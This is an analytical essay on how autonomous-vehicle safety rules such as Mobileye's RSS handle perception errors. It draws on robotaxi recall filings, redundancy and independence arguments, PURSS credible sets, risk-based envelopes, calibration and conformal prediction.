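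Waymo explains in its NHTSA recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), that the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its track. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says this mismatch in orientation caused the software to wrongly predict where the pickup would go.

Waymo does not disclose the predicted path or the pickup's angle. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move along the line of its body. If a pickup travels at 10 m/s with its body turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel, that prediction includes a false sideways speed of 3.4 m/s. After one second, the predicted position would be off by almost the width of a lane, and a blocked lane could appear about to clear.

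As with the bus, the company describes a prediction error and does not mention a wrong position or speed in its filing. If both were right, RSS would have required braking for a slower vehicle partly in the car's lane. If the pickup's orientation had also corrupted the estimate of its current velocity, RSS would have received a wrong sideways speed. A small sideways margin would have helped if the software had only misjudged how far the pickup stuck out, but it would not have covered a speed error of several metres per second.

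The second collision matters more than the first in judging whether errors average out, because two cars with the same kind of software encountered the same unusual arrangement and failed in the same way within minutes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out that extra readings do not correct a wrong model, and the same is true of extra cars that share the model. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

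### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, filed two recalls in May 2025 with different causes. One followed a collision between a Zoox robotaxi and a car in Las Vegas on 8 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway will continue into the robotaxi's lane, when the car instead stops. Zoox does not mention any error in detecting the car.

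In the other case, Zoox names a detection failure as the cause. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the first collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle moving at less than 0.5 m/s might not detect a person lying in certain places next to it, and could therefore set off "without continuing to detect" that person. Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles and updated the software in the 270 affected vehicles.

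For a rule model, the fallen rider would have been a missed object, so the RSS ban on setting off in a dangerous situation could not have protected the rider, and neither could a margin on position or speed. The Zoox vehicle could also lose track of a person at the same distance where the RSS proof for hidden road users treats detection as certain.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports six events in April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software in those cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a semantic error in perception, and the second a planning error.

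The filing, which covers 3,871 vehicles, reports no collisions. If a rule model had used the same information, its input about which lanes were open would have been wrong. A margin would not help, because the software could locate every cone perfectly and still not recognise that together they closed the lane. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

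On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect heavy smoke. The RSS rule for blocked views helps only if the car detects what is blocking its view, so if it misses the smoke, it treats the road ahead as empty.

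## Mobileye's answer: separate validation and redundant sensing

Shortly after the Tempe crash, Mobileye's chief executive conceded that even detecting and classifying objects is challenging (Shashua, in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*). RSS nevertheless has no term for a missed or misread object, because Mobileye wants engineers to keep perception errors out of the rules and measure them separately.

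### The case for leaving perception errors out of the rules

Driving policy is hard to test on recordings because other drivers react to what the car does. A recording of a car waiting at a junction doesn't show what would have happened if the car had pulled out, so engineers must collect new driving data whenever they change the planning code.

Mobileye argues that because perception has a clear ground truth, engineers can record and label a drive once, then run every new version of the software on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car's driving changes what its sensors pick up, but they consider the effect minor and think engineers can correct for it by altering the recorded data. Mobileye also has recordings of billions of miles of driving from its driver-assistance customers. Regulators don't have to compromise over perception, because fewer perception mistakes make a car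 both safer and better, whereas more cautious driving can make it safer but cause it to block the road.

If the rules allowed for perception errors, following distances would have to grow on every trip to cover rare errors, and the longer distances still wouldn't cover missed objects. It seems better to prove that the driving policy causes no crashes when the world model is right, and then to measure how often the world model is wrong. Mobileye expresses the result as a mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of hours a system runs before it fails. Its goal is an infinite MTBF for the driving policy, while regulators would choose a finite one for perception.

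Engineers would measure how often perception fails instead of assuming that it is correct. The argument is good if they can measure the rate of failures this rare.

### Which errors count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count only perception errors that change whether the software classifies a situation as dangerous under RSS. A safety-critical miss occurs when it classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it classifies a safe situation as dangerous. Failing to detect a parked car behind a crash barrier does not count, because the classification stays the same.

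The researchers expect ordinary measurement errors to be harmless most of the time, because a comfortable driving policy keeps the car well beyond the minimum safe distance. If the safe distance is 79.1 metres and the car normally follows at 90, it can misjudge the gap by several metres and still be at a safe distance. But this margin disappears when another driver cuts in.

Sideways errors matter more than errors of the same size along the lane. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, a sideways error of five metres puts the vehicle in the wrong lane. The RSS paper therefore measures sideways position in lane widths. On lanes 3.5 metres wide, this error is 1.4 lanes, which is unacceptable, while a five-metre error along the lane is only 3 percent of the distance.

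### Two votes out of three

The target is one safety-critical mistake per billion hours of driving. An average American drives fewer than 300 hours a year and would have to live for 3.3 million years to expect one mistake at that rate. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three perception subsystems instead, each built independently on a different technology. Each one classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car acts on the majority result, as in SFF.

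Let $p$ be an upper limit on the probability that a subsystem makes a safety-critical miss in an hour of driving, and suppose the same limit holds for ghosts. If failures were independent, two particular subsystems would both miss with a probability of at most $p^2$. The paper allows for some connection between them through a factor $c$:

$$P[\text{A and B both miss}]\ \le\ c\,P[\text{A misses}]\,P[\text{B misses}]\ \le\ c\,p^2$$

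Independent failures give $c=1$. If the two subsystems always fail together, $c$ is $1/p$.

The majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most $3cp^2$. The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most $6cp^2$.

If $p$ is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 hours, the bound is $6c$ × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target only if $c$ is below about 1.7. This means that when one subsystem fails, the chance that a particular other one fails with it must be no more than one in 60,000.

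Each subsystem needs something like 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion, but the exact figure matters. A subsystem that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of running that long without a failure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. After 100,000 hours, the upper limit on $p$ is three times higher, and the bound on the combined system's failure rate is nine times higher because it scales with the square of $p$.

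### How could anyone measure c?

Testing each subsystem separately measures $p$ but not $c$. To measure $c$, engineers have to run the subsystems on the same drives and count the failures they share. A particular pair may share a miss only once in six billion hours. The combined limit for all three pairs and both kinds of mistake is one shared failure in a billion hours, and the vote was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary.

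*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches this result more generally. It describes the dependence between failures by a correlation $\rho$, which is zero when failures are independent and one when they always coincide. The probability that two subsystems fail together is then about $\rho p+p^2$, so $c$ is roughly $1+\rho/p$. With $p$ at 10⁻⁵, $\rho$ would have to be below about 7×10⁻⁶. The amount of data needed to establish such a low correlation grows in the same way as the amount needed to test the whole system directly.

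Even a much stronger connection could go unnoticed. If each subsystem shared a tenth of its failures with each of the others, $c$ would be 10,000 and the bound would be 6,000 times the target. Yet 100,000 hours of joint recordings would more likely than not contain no shared failure.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reach a similar view about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

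### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

An experiment can test independence at lower levels of reliability. The best-known one dates from 1986, when aircraft and railway signalling already used voting between separately written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor.

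The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests first. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference version.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

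The average hides a wide range. Knight and Leveson list the shared failures for each pairing of a Virginia program with a California one, from which $c$ is easy to calculate:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Shared failures | Expected if independent | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 | about 2,300 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | about 1,100 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 | 2.3 |
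| 3 and 12 | 2,297 and 427 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 9 and 20 | 53 and 936 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Every time program 8 failed, program 20 failed as well, so adding program 20 as a backup would not have helped. Other pairs failed independently, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones would.

Some shared faults came from a gap in the programmers' understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

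Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one application they tested, and say only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

Mobileye could more convincingly object that all 27 programs received the same input, whereas a camera and a radar measure different things. The experiment therefore more closely resembles two networks sharing a camera than a camera paired with a radar.

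### Do different sensors fail separately?

Gottschalk and colleagues tested neural networks on simple tasks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and found that the two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.71. Training the two networks on different examples reduced it to 0.58. Changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. A special training penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate.

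They also gave networks different views of three-dimensional digits to stand in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but still not enough to achieve the hoped-for reduction in test data. The researchers warn that the result doesn't apply directly to real cameras, lidar and radar.

These networks were wrong about 10 percent of the time, so a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a $c$ of about 6. With the same correlation at $p$ = 10⁻⁵, $c$ would be about 58,000. Engineers therefore can't measure $c$ on common errors and assume it stays the same for rare ones.

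The RSS paper argues that $c$ is low because the sensors fail for different physical reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by weather but not by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera is likely to miss an object, while the lidar is likely to report a ghost because its light reflects off particles in the air. The paper counts misses and ghosts separately, so these two failures don't form a majority for the same mistake.

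Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a subsystem that works poorly in fog can classify high speeds as dangerous. The car then drives slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm. This only works if the software detects the fog, and Zoox's 2026 recall concerned software that might not detect heavy smoke.

The physical argument is convincing for weather and reflections but much weaker for errors of interpretation, which caused most of the crashes in the previous section. Camera and lidar networks could both locate a pickup towed at an angle but misjudge its movement, if engineers trained them on traffic in which vehicles point the way they are going. Shared labels could have the same effect. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes labelling data automatically and training smaller "student" networks to imitate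 a large "teacher". If the camera and lidar networks learn from the same teacher, they may learn the same errors.

A shared map could also cause subsystems to fail together, because an outdated lane position could mislead every subsystem that uses it. Some tasks can't be checked by a second type of sensor. For example, neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

### From three subsystems to two

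Mobileye's current design, which it calls True Redundancy, has two main subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two world models, each with its own RSS check, whereas many companies combine all their sensors into a single world model. Mobileye built separate test fleets to show that each subsystem could drive without the other.

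When two subsystems disagree, there is no majority, so engineers have to choose which type of error they would rather risk. The table compares the possible rules for $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$.

| Rule | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Two subsystems, either can raise the alarm | $cp^2$: one in 10 billion hours | up to $2p$: one in 50,000 hours |
| Two subsystems, both must agree to raise it | up to $2p$: one in 50,000 hours | $cp^2$: one in 10 billion hours |
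| Three subsystems, majority decides | $3cp^2$: one in 3.3 billion hours | $3cp^2$: one in 3.3 billion hours |

Mobileye's safety methodology gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. This is the first row with $c$ set to 1. The methodology omits that ghosts add up under the same rule. At one ghost per 50,000 hours, the rate would be 20,000 times the RSS paper's target.

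This may be tolerable if most ghosts are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs*, by researchers at Intel and Mobileye, supports this for German motorways. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. But some drivers follow that closely, and to meet the original target, no more than one ghost in 20,000 could end in a crash.

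Mobileye's estimates of the testing it needs have also fallen. Its *True Redundancy* gives tens of thousands of hours for each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that merges its sensor data early. After 30,000 hours without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below 10⁻⁴. The two subsystems would then miss the same danger at most $c$ times in 100 million hours.

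Shashua likens the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which he suggests are unlikely to crash at the same time. The comparison is fair for software bugs, but an unusual road scene affects both subsystems in the same way, so both could fail together.

The slides, which cite material from 2024, return to groups of three. For a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake hard, camera, radar and lidar vote. Voting doesn't work for a question such as where the lane is, because three systems may give three different answers. Mobileye therefore uses a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result can be wrong only if two of the three fail:

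- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

This gives the same $3cp^2$ as a majority vote. The slides state the theorem for independent failures, which again assumes $c = 1$.

A Mobileye fact sheet proposes three levels of redundancy facing forward and two everywhere else, so three independent views may not be available all around the car. The fallen e-scooter rider in San Francisco lay beside the Zoox vehicle, where Mobileye's proposal would provide two levels.

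Mobileye can fairly reply that redundancy has benefits that don't depend on the value of $c$. If one subsystem fails, the car can keep driving with the other instead of stopping at once. Each subsystem also uses some variety of methods. The cameras, for example, detect vehicles both by recognising patterns and by triangulating between several images. A second subsystem that catches only half of the first one's misses still halves the miss rate, which is worth having.

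### What counts as a failure, and how many are acceptable

Mobileye's safety methodology defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash", which is a much narrower category than a safety-critical miss. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and fails to detect a stationary car between 150 and 90 metres away. This is a safety-critical miss because the situation was dangerous during that time. On a dry road the ego vehicle can still stop by braking at 5 m/s², so the miss isn't an error by Mobileye's definition. If the road is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 13 m/s, and the same miss counts as an error.

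The narrower definition makes sense for predicting crashes, but it weakens the argument from ground truth. Two people will agree that there was a car in the lane. To decide whether a crash was inevitable, they also need to know how the ego vehicle would have braked and what everyone else would have done. They can't learn that from a recording of a different drive, which is why Mobileye treated driving policy separately.

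*MTBF Model for AVs* deals with this by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where such an error causes a collision. This requires another independence assumption, that the errors don't depend on the situations. The two coincided in the case of the towed pickup in Phoenix, which was both hard to interpret and in the vehicle's path.

How much all this matters depends on the target, and Mobileye has published several. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a repost of Mobileye's case for redundancy, calls for an MTBF 1,000 times the human figure, or 50 million hours. That puts the human figure at 50,000 hours. More recently, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, asked only that the whole system do at least as well as human statistics, provided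 that it also eliminates unreasonable risk. With a three-way vote and $p$ at 10⁻⁵, these targets tolerate very different amounts of linkage:

| Target | Highest permitted $c$ | Share of one subsystem's failures that another may share |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in a billion hours | 1.7 | 1 in 60,000 |
| One in 50 million hours | 33 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One in 50,000 hours (human level) | 33,000 | 1 in 3 |

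Mobileye's method looks sound for showing that a car is about as safe as a human driver. The independence assumption hardly matters for that target, which a car could meet even if its subsystems shared a third of their failures. But showing that a car meets the original promise of one mistake in a billion hours depends on a value of $c$ that nobody has a practical way to measure.

Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company plans to run a robotaxi service in one US city. The service will soon give Mobileye more driving hours of its own to use for validation. With 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day and no perception failures, it could demonstrate an MTBF of 50,000 hours with 95 percent confidence in 15 days. Demonstrating an MTBF of 50 million hours would take 41 years, and a billion hours would take more than 800 years.

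## Widening RSS by probability: PURSS and risk-based safety envelopes

Mobileye keeps perception errors out of the RSS rules and measures them separately. Engineers can instead build the errors into the rules. The perception software then outputs a measure of uncertainty for each object, and the car leaves more room when the uncertainty is high.

In *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety, 2020), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues applied this idea to RSS. The paper grew out of an earlier proposal by Czarnecki and Salay to state safety requirements for perception in terms of its uncertainty. Three of the six researchers worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada and three at Intel. One of the Intel researchers, Jack Weast, had decided against putting probabilities into the RSS formulas a few months earlier, in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Participants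 at SafeAI 2020, a workshop in New York, voted *PURSS* one of the two best papers.

### Which misperceptions create a risk

PURSS starts from the actions that RSS allows. Let $s$ be the real situation, $s'$ the situation in the world model, and $\text{Safe}(s)$ the set of actions that RSS guarantees to be safe in $s$. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain the definition. A misperception potentially causes a safety risk if the world model allows at least one action that is not safe in the real situation:

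$$\text{Safe}(s')\not\subseteq\text{Safe}(s)$$

In the usual example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 80 metres behind another car. The lead car is actually travelling at 29 m/s, so the safe distance is 82.8 metres and the ego vehicle must brake. If the world model wrongly puts the lead car's speed at 30 m/s, the safe distance is calculated as 79.1 metres and the ego vehicle may hold its speed, which creates a risk. At a gap of 90 metres, the same error changes nothing, because RSS allows the same actions either way. Czarnecki calls such an error safety-irrelevant in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*.

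If the error is in the opposite direction, the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. Under the PURSS definition, neither this error nor most ghost objects count as a risk, because braking is also safe in the real situation. Mobileye's category of safety-critical ghosts does include these errors, so a company that tested perception only against the PURSS definition would overlook unnecessary emergency stops.

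In another respect, the PURSS definition is stricter, because it compares whole sets of actions. Suppose the software detects a lorry too close ahead but misses a cyclist on the right. The scene is dangerous with or without the cyclist, but the rules permit a swerve to the right only in the world model, where the cyclist is missing.

### The credible set

A car on the road can't apply this definition, because it doesn't know the real situation. PURSS therefore replaces the single world model with a credible set, the set of possible true situations that contains the real one with a stated probability $\alpha$. The ego vehicle may take an action only if RSS allows it in every situation in the set $S$:

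$$\text{Safe}(S)=\bigcap_{s\in S}\text{Safe}(s)$$

Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is, with 95 percent confidence, between 29 and 31 metres away. The car may do only what would be safe at every distance in that range.

Czarnecki replaces each number in the world model with an interval, each discrete value with a list of possible values, and each object's class with a broader class that includes the alternatives. The software then calculates any derived quantities from the intervals and lists.

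The broader classes might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the victim. A car using PURSS would have had to allow for the most demanding type in the set. But "pedestrian" would have been in the set only if the software had given it enough probability, and the NTSB's timeline records only the type the software chose at each moment.

The guarantee is a lower bound. For every action $a$ that the set allows,

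$$P\big[a\in\text{Safe}(s)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where $s$ is again the real situation. Whenever the real situation is in the set, every allowed action is safe in it, and the real situation is in the set with probability $\alpha$. The true figure can be higher, because an action may also be safe in some situations outside the set.

Salay and colleagues illustrate the method with a lead car whose estimated speed is 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The speed becomes an interval from 29 to 31 m/s at 68 percent confidence and from 28 to 32 m/s at 95 percent. Only the lower end affects the safe following distance. With the RSS parameters used throughout, that distance rises from 79.1 metres to 82.8 at 68 percent confidence and 86.4 at 95 percent.

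This margin has an advantage over a fixed one because it can change from moment to moment. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s in clear weather and 2 m/s in heavy rain. At 95 percent confidence, the car needs 82.8 metres in clear weather and 93.1 metres in heavy rain. A car with a fixed margin would have to keep 93.1 metres in both conditions.

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, 2025) found a similar benefit in experiments with a driving agent. Unreliable perception made the agent drive defensively. When it also received the current level of uncertainty as an input, it adapted to the situation and generally finished its task faster. The agent had no rule model, so the result supports reporting uncertainty but does not test the PURSS guarantee.

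### How high the confidence level has to be

Salay and colleagues make the confidence level adjustable. Their example uses 95 percent, which would be far too low for a real car. Raising the level makes the car safer but slows its progress, and they leave the balance between the two to future work.

The bound applies to one update of the world model. At ten updates a second, a 95 percent set omits the real situation in about 1,800 of the 36,000 updates in an hour. RSS needs a safe action at every update, so the chances of error add up. Over $n$ updates, the bound guarantees only a probability of at least $1-n(1-\alpha)$ that every action was safe. At 95 percent, this guaranteed probability falls to zero after 20 updates, or two seconds of driving.

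Half of the 1,800 errors are harmless in the car-following example, because in those cases the lead car is faster than the set allows for. The table includes only the dangerous half and assumes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error distribution. The last column again uses cars five metres long.

| Lead speed allowed for | Standard deviations below the estimate | Safe distance | Updates in which the lead car is slower | Cars per lane per hour |
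|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 0 | 79.1 m | 18,000 an hour | 1,280 |
| 29 m/s | 1 | 82.8 m | 5,700 an hour | 1,230 |
| 28 m/s | 2 | 86.4 m | 820 an hour | 1,180 |
| 27 m/s | 3 | 89.8 m | 49 an hour | 1,140 |
| 25 m/s | 5 | 96.3 m | one in 97 hours | 1,070 |
| 22.5 m/s | 7.5 | 103.7 m | one in 870 million hours | 990 |

The RSS paper's target is one safety-critical error in a billion hours. For this one quantity, the car can meet the target by allowing for just over 7.5 standard deviations, which requires a gap of about 104 metres. That is 25 metres more than with no allowance, and it reduces the lane's capacity by a little under a quarter. These changes are surprisingly small for a reduction from thousands of errors an hour to one in a billion hours, because the tails of a Gaussian distribution shrink so fast that each extra standard deviation cuts the error rate by a much larger factor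 than the last.

A real world model contains many uncertain quantities, and the credible set must contain the true values of all of them at once. Twenty road users, each with an uncertain distance and an uncertain speed, give 40 such quantities. To be 95 percent sure that all 40 true values lie inside their intervals, without assuming independent errors, engineers would have to widen each interval to about 3.2 standard deviations. This would increase the following distance from 86.4 to 90.6 metres, which is again a modest increase if the errors are Gaussian.

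Czarnecki proposed demanding the highest certainty only for the most important questions. In his example, the software must first determine whether anything obstructs the lane ahead, and its distance to within 5 centimetres, at a risk level of 10⁻⁹ whenever the car is within its operating conditions. It must then determine whether the obstruction is static or a vehicle that the car can follow. For this second question, Czarnecki accepts an answer at a risk level of 10⁻⁴, with the distance to within 25 centimetres and the speed to within 0.5 m/s, 90 percent of the time. When the software can't determine the kind of obstruction with enough certainty, the car must take an action that is safe for both.

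This makes the task more manageable, but the second question isn't always less serious. A car following at 79.1 metres relies on the answer, and in the earlier example a wrong answer led it to hit a stationary car at 76 km/h. Czarnecki also gives no unit of time for his risk levels. If they apply to each update, and there are ten updates a second, 10⁻⁹ means one error in about 28,000 hours and 10⁻⁴ means 3.6 errors an hour.

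In the same slides, written while *PURSS* was still under review, Czarnecki conceded that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires. He considered machine learning useful for anticipating trouble and so reducing risk further ahead. He also noted that RSS already makes a car more cautious than a human driver, for instance when negotiating a merge.

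### Limiting the risk of too small an envelope

Merging was the test case for a second way of adding probability to RSS. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, from the German research institute fortiss, set a limit on the safety envelope instead of the world model. The safety envelope is the region around the vehicle that must stay clear for the guarantee to hold. If $E$ is the envelope that RSS would require with perfect information, $\hat{E}$ the envelope that the car actually uses, and $\beta$ the chosen risk threshold, the condition is

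$$P\big[E>\hat{E}\big]\ \le\ \beta$$

Bernhard and colleagues find the envelope through an iterative worst-case analysis. In the car-following example, such a search could work as follows with a risk threshold of 5 percent. The software first allows for lead speeds down to 29 m/s. The worst case in that range requires 82.8 metres, but the chance that the lead car is slower is 16 percent, which is above the threshold. Allowing for speeds down to 28.5 m/s requires 84.6 metres and lowers that chance to 7 percent. At 28.36 m/s, the distance is 85.1 metres and the chance is 5 percent, so the search stops.

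The result is slightly shorter than the 86.4 metres from PURSS because the threshold counts only the errors that make the envelope too small. The difference grows when more than one quantity is uncertain. Suppose the measured gap also has an error, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A credible set made of separate intervals has to allow for the worst gap and the worst speed together, although they rarely coincide. At 95 percent confidence, this requires a measured gap of 91.7 metres. If the two errors are independent, a limit of 5 percent on the total risk requires only about 86 metres. Unlike separate intervals, the limit on total risk requires knowing how the errors are related.

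Bernhard and colleagues tested their method in a simulated motorway merge against several baseline safety architectures. They report that the balance between safety and performance changed with the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. Designers can therefore use the risk threshold to adjust how permissive the system is, a control that plain RSS lacks. But the simulation can't show which threshold is acceptable, or whether a real perception system's errors follow the distribution used in the calculation.

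Fränzle and Hein (2024) study the same trade-off for cyber-physical systems in general, meaning software-controlled machines that act on the physical world. They rewrite a safety condition so that decisions meet a risk target despite misperception, while keeping the system as available as possible.

### Whether the reported uncertainty is right

Salay and colleagues' method requires the perception software to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Engineers check this by grouping detections by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. In an example from Hoss and colleagues, the software reports pedestrians with 80 to 90 percent confidence, but a pedestrian is present in only 70 percent of those cases, so the software is overconfident. For speeds and positions, engineers count how often the stated interval contained the true value.

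Neural networks are often overconfident, and small miscalibrations have large effects at high confidence levels. Suppose the software reports a standard deviation of 1 m/s for the lead car's speed when it is really 1.5 m/s. An allowance of 7.5 reported standard deviations then covers only five real ones. According to the table, the lead car is slower than the allowance covers once in 97 hours instead of once in about a billion hours, so underestimating the standard deviation by a third makes dangerous errors about ten million times more frequent.

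The shape of the error distribution matters as much as its width. If one speed reading in a million comes from a radar reflection off the wrong vehicle, then at ten readings per second the ego vehicle receives such a reading about every 28 hours. The size of these errors doesn't depend on the standard deviation of ordinary noise, so no margin set as a multiple of that standard deviation reliably covers them.

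Calibration is also an average, so good overall calibration can hide poor calibration in some conditions. Suppose a car does 5 percent of its driving in rain, and its intervals contain the true value in 96 percent of updates in dry weather and 76 percent in rain. Overall coverage is exactly 95 percent, but the car has far too little margin in rain.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator to test how a detector's confidence changes with combinations of rain, darkness and fog, and with a parked ambulance blocking part of the view. In the difficult cases, confidence rose late and was unstable, and in one it dropped again after first increasing. The researchers judged that the car would not have had enough time to react. These are single simulated cases, selected to show severe failures, so they don't measure how often real detectors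 behave this way. They still matter for PURSS, which most needs reliable confidence values in these conditions.

In a summary of *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Toyota Research Institute (2024) warned that planners that account for uncertainty may be sensitive to miscalibration, and that nobody had yet measured how sensitive. In *Limits of probabilistic safety guarantees when considering human uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) examined a related weakness in methods that learn "confidence tubes", regions that contain a person's future path with a chosen probability, and derive from them a safety guarantee of the same probability.

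Engineers can check a 95 percent interval with a few thousand labelled examples. Of 10,000 intervals, about 500 should miss the true value, so 600 misses would clearly show a problem. They can't check an interval of 7.5 standard deviations this way, because even a perfectly calibrated system would produce only one dangerous miss in roughly a billion hours. The confidence level is therefore hard to check for the same reason as Mobileye's factor $c$.

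### Credible sets without a bell curve

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does not need the Gaussian assumption. Engineers take labelled examples held out from training and score how badly the network's output fits the true answer in each. They then choose a cut-off that, say, 95 percent of the examples meet. In operation, the software keeps every possible answer that meets the cut-off. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, this set contains the true answer with at least 95 percent probability, whatever the distribution of the errors.

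*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a "shield", a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Like PURSS, the shield allows an action only if it is allowed for every state in the set. In the test system, a small wheeled robot in a simulator stands in for an aircraft steering along the centre line of a taxiway. A network classifies each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. The controller then steers left, right or straight on. The researchers used 5,500 images, 15 percent of them for calibration.

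Scarbro and colleagues calculated outcomes over up to 30 steps at confidence levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent. Higher confidence made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also produced larger sets of states, and more often no action was safe for every state in the set, which they call being "stuck". At 95 percent, the aircraft completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that assumed perfect perception. At the higher levels, it completed its run less often because it was very likely to get stuck.

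A car that gets stuck at low speed can stop and wait, but stopping in a live motorway lane is itself dangerous, so the rule model would need a fallback there. RSS has one advantage over the taxiing system, because braking is usually allowed and satisfies the limits for all the vehicles ahead. But sideways conflicts can leave a car with no action that is safe for every member of the set.

Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data. With $n$ calibration examples, the method cannot exclude anything at confidence levels above $n/(n+1)$. The 825 images in the taxiing study allow at most 99.88 percent confidence. To hold errors to one in a billion hours at ten updates a second, engineers would need about 36 trillion labelled examples, which is again a billion hours of driving.

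The condition that new cases come from the same source is also hard to meet when the filter changes how the vehicle moves. Scarbro and colleagues took their images with the robot placed at random positions on the taxiway. A robot under the shield's control reaches a different mix of positions, so the 95 percent may not hold. They suggest recollecting the data with the shield active and repeating the calibration several times, but leave open whether this gives a guarantee. A car has the same problem if PURSS makes it follow at a greater distance, because perception then handles objects farther away than it did during calibration.

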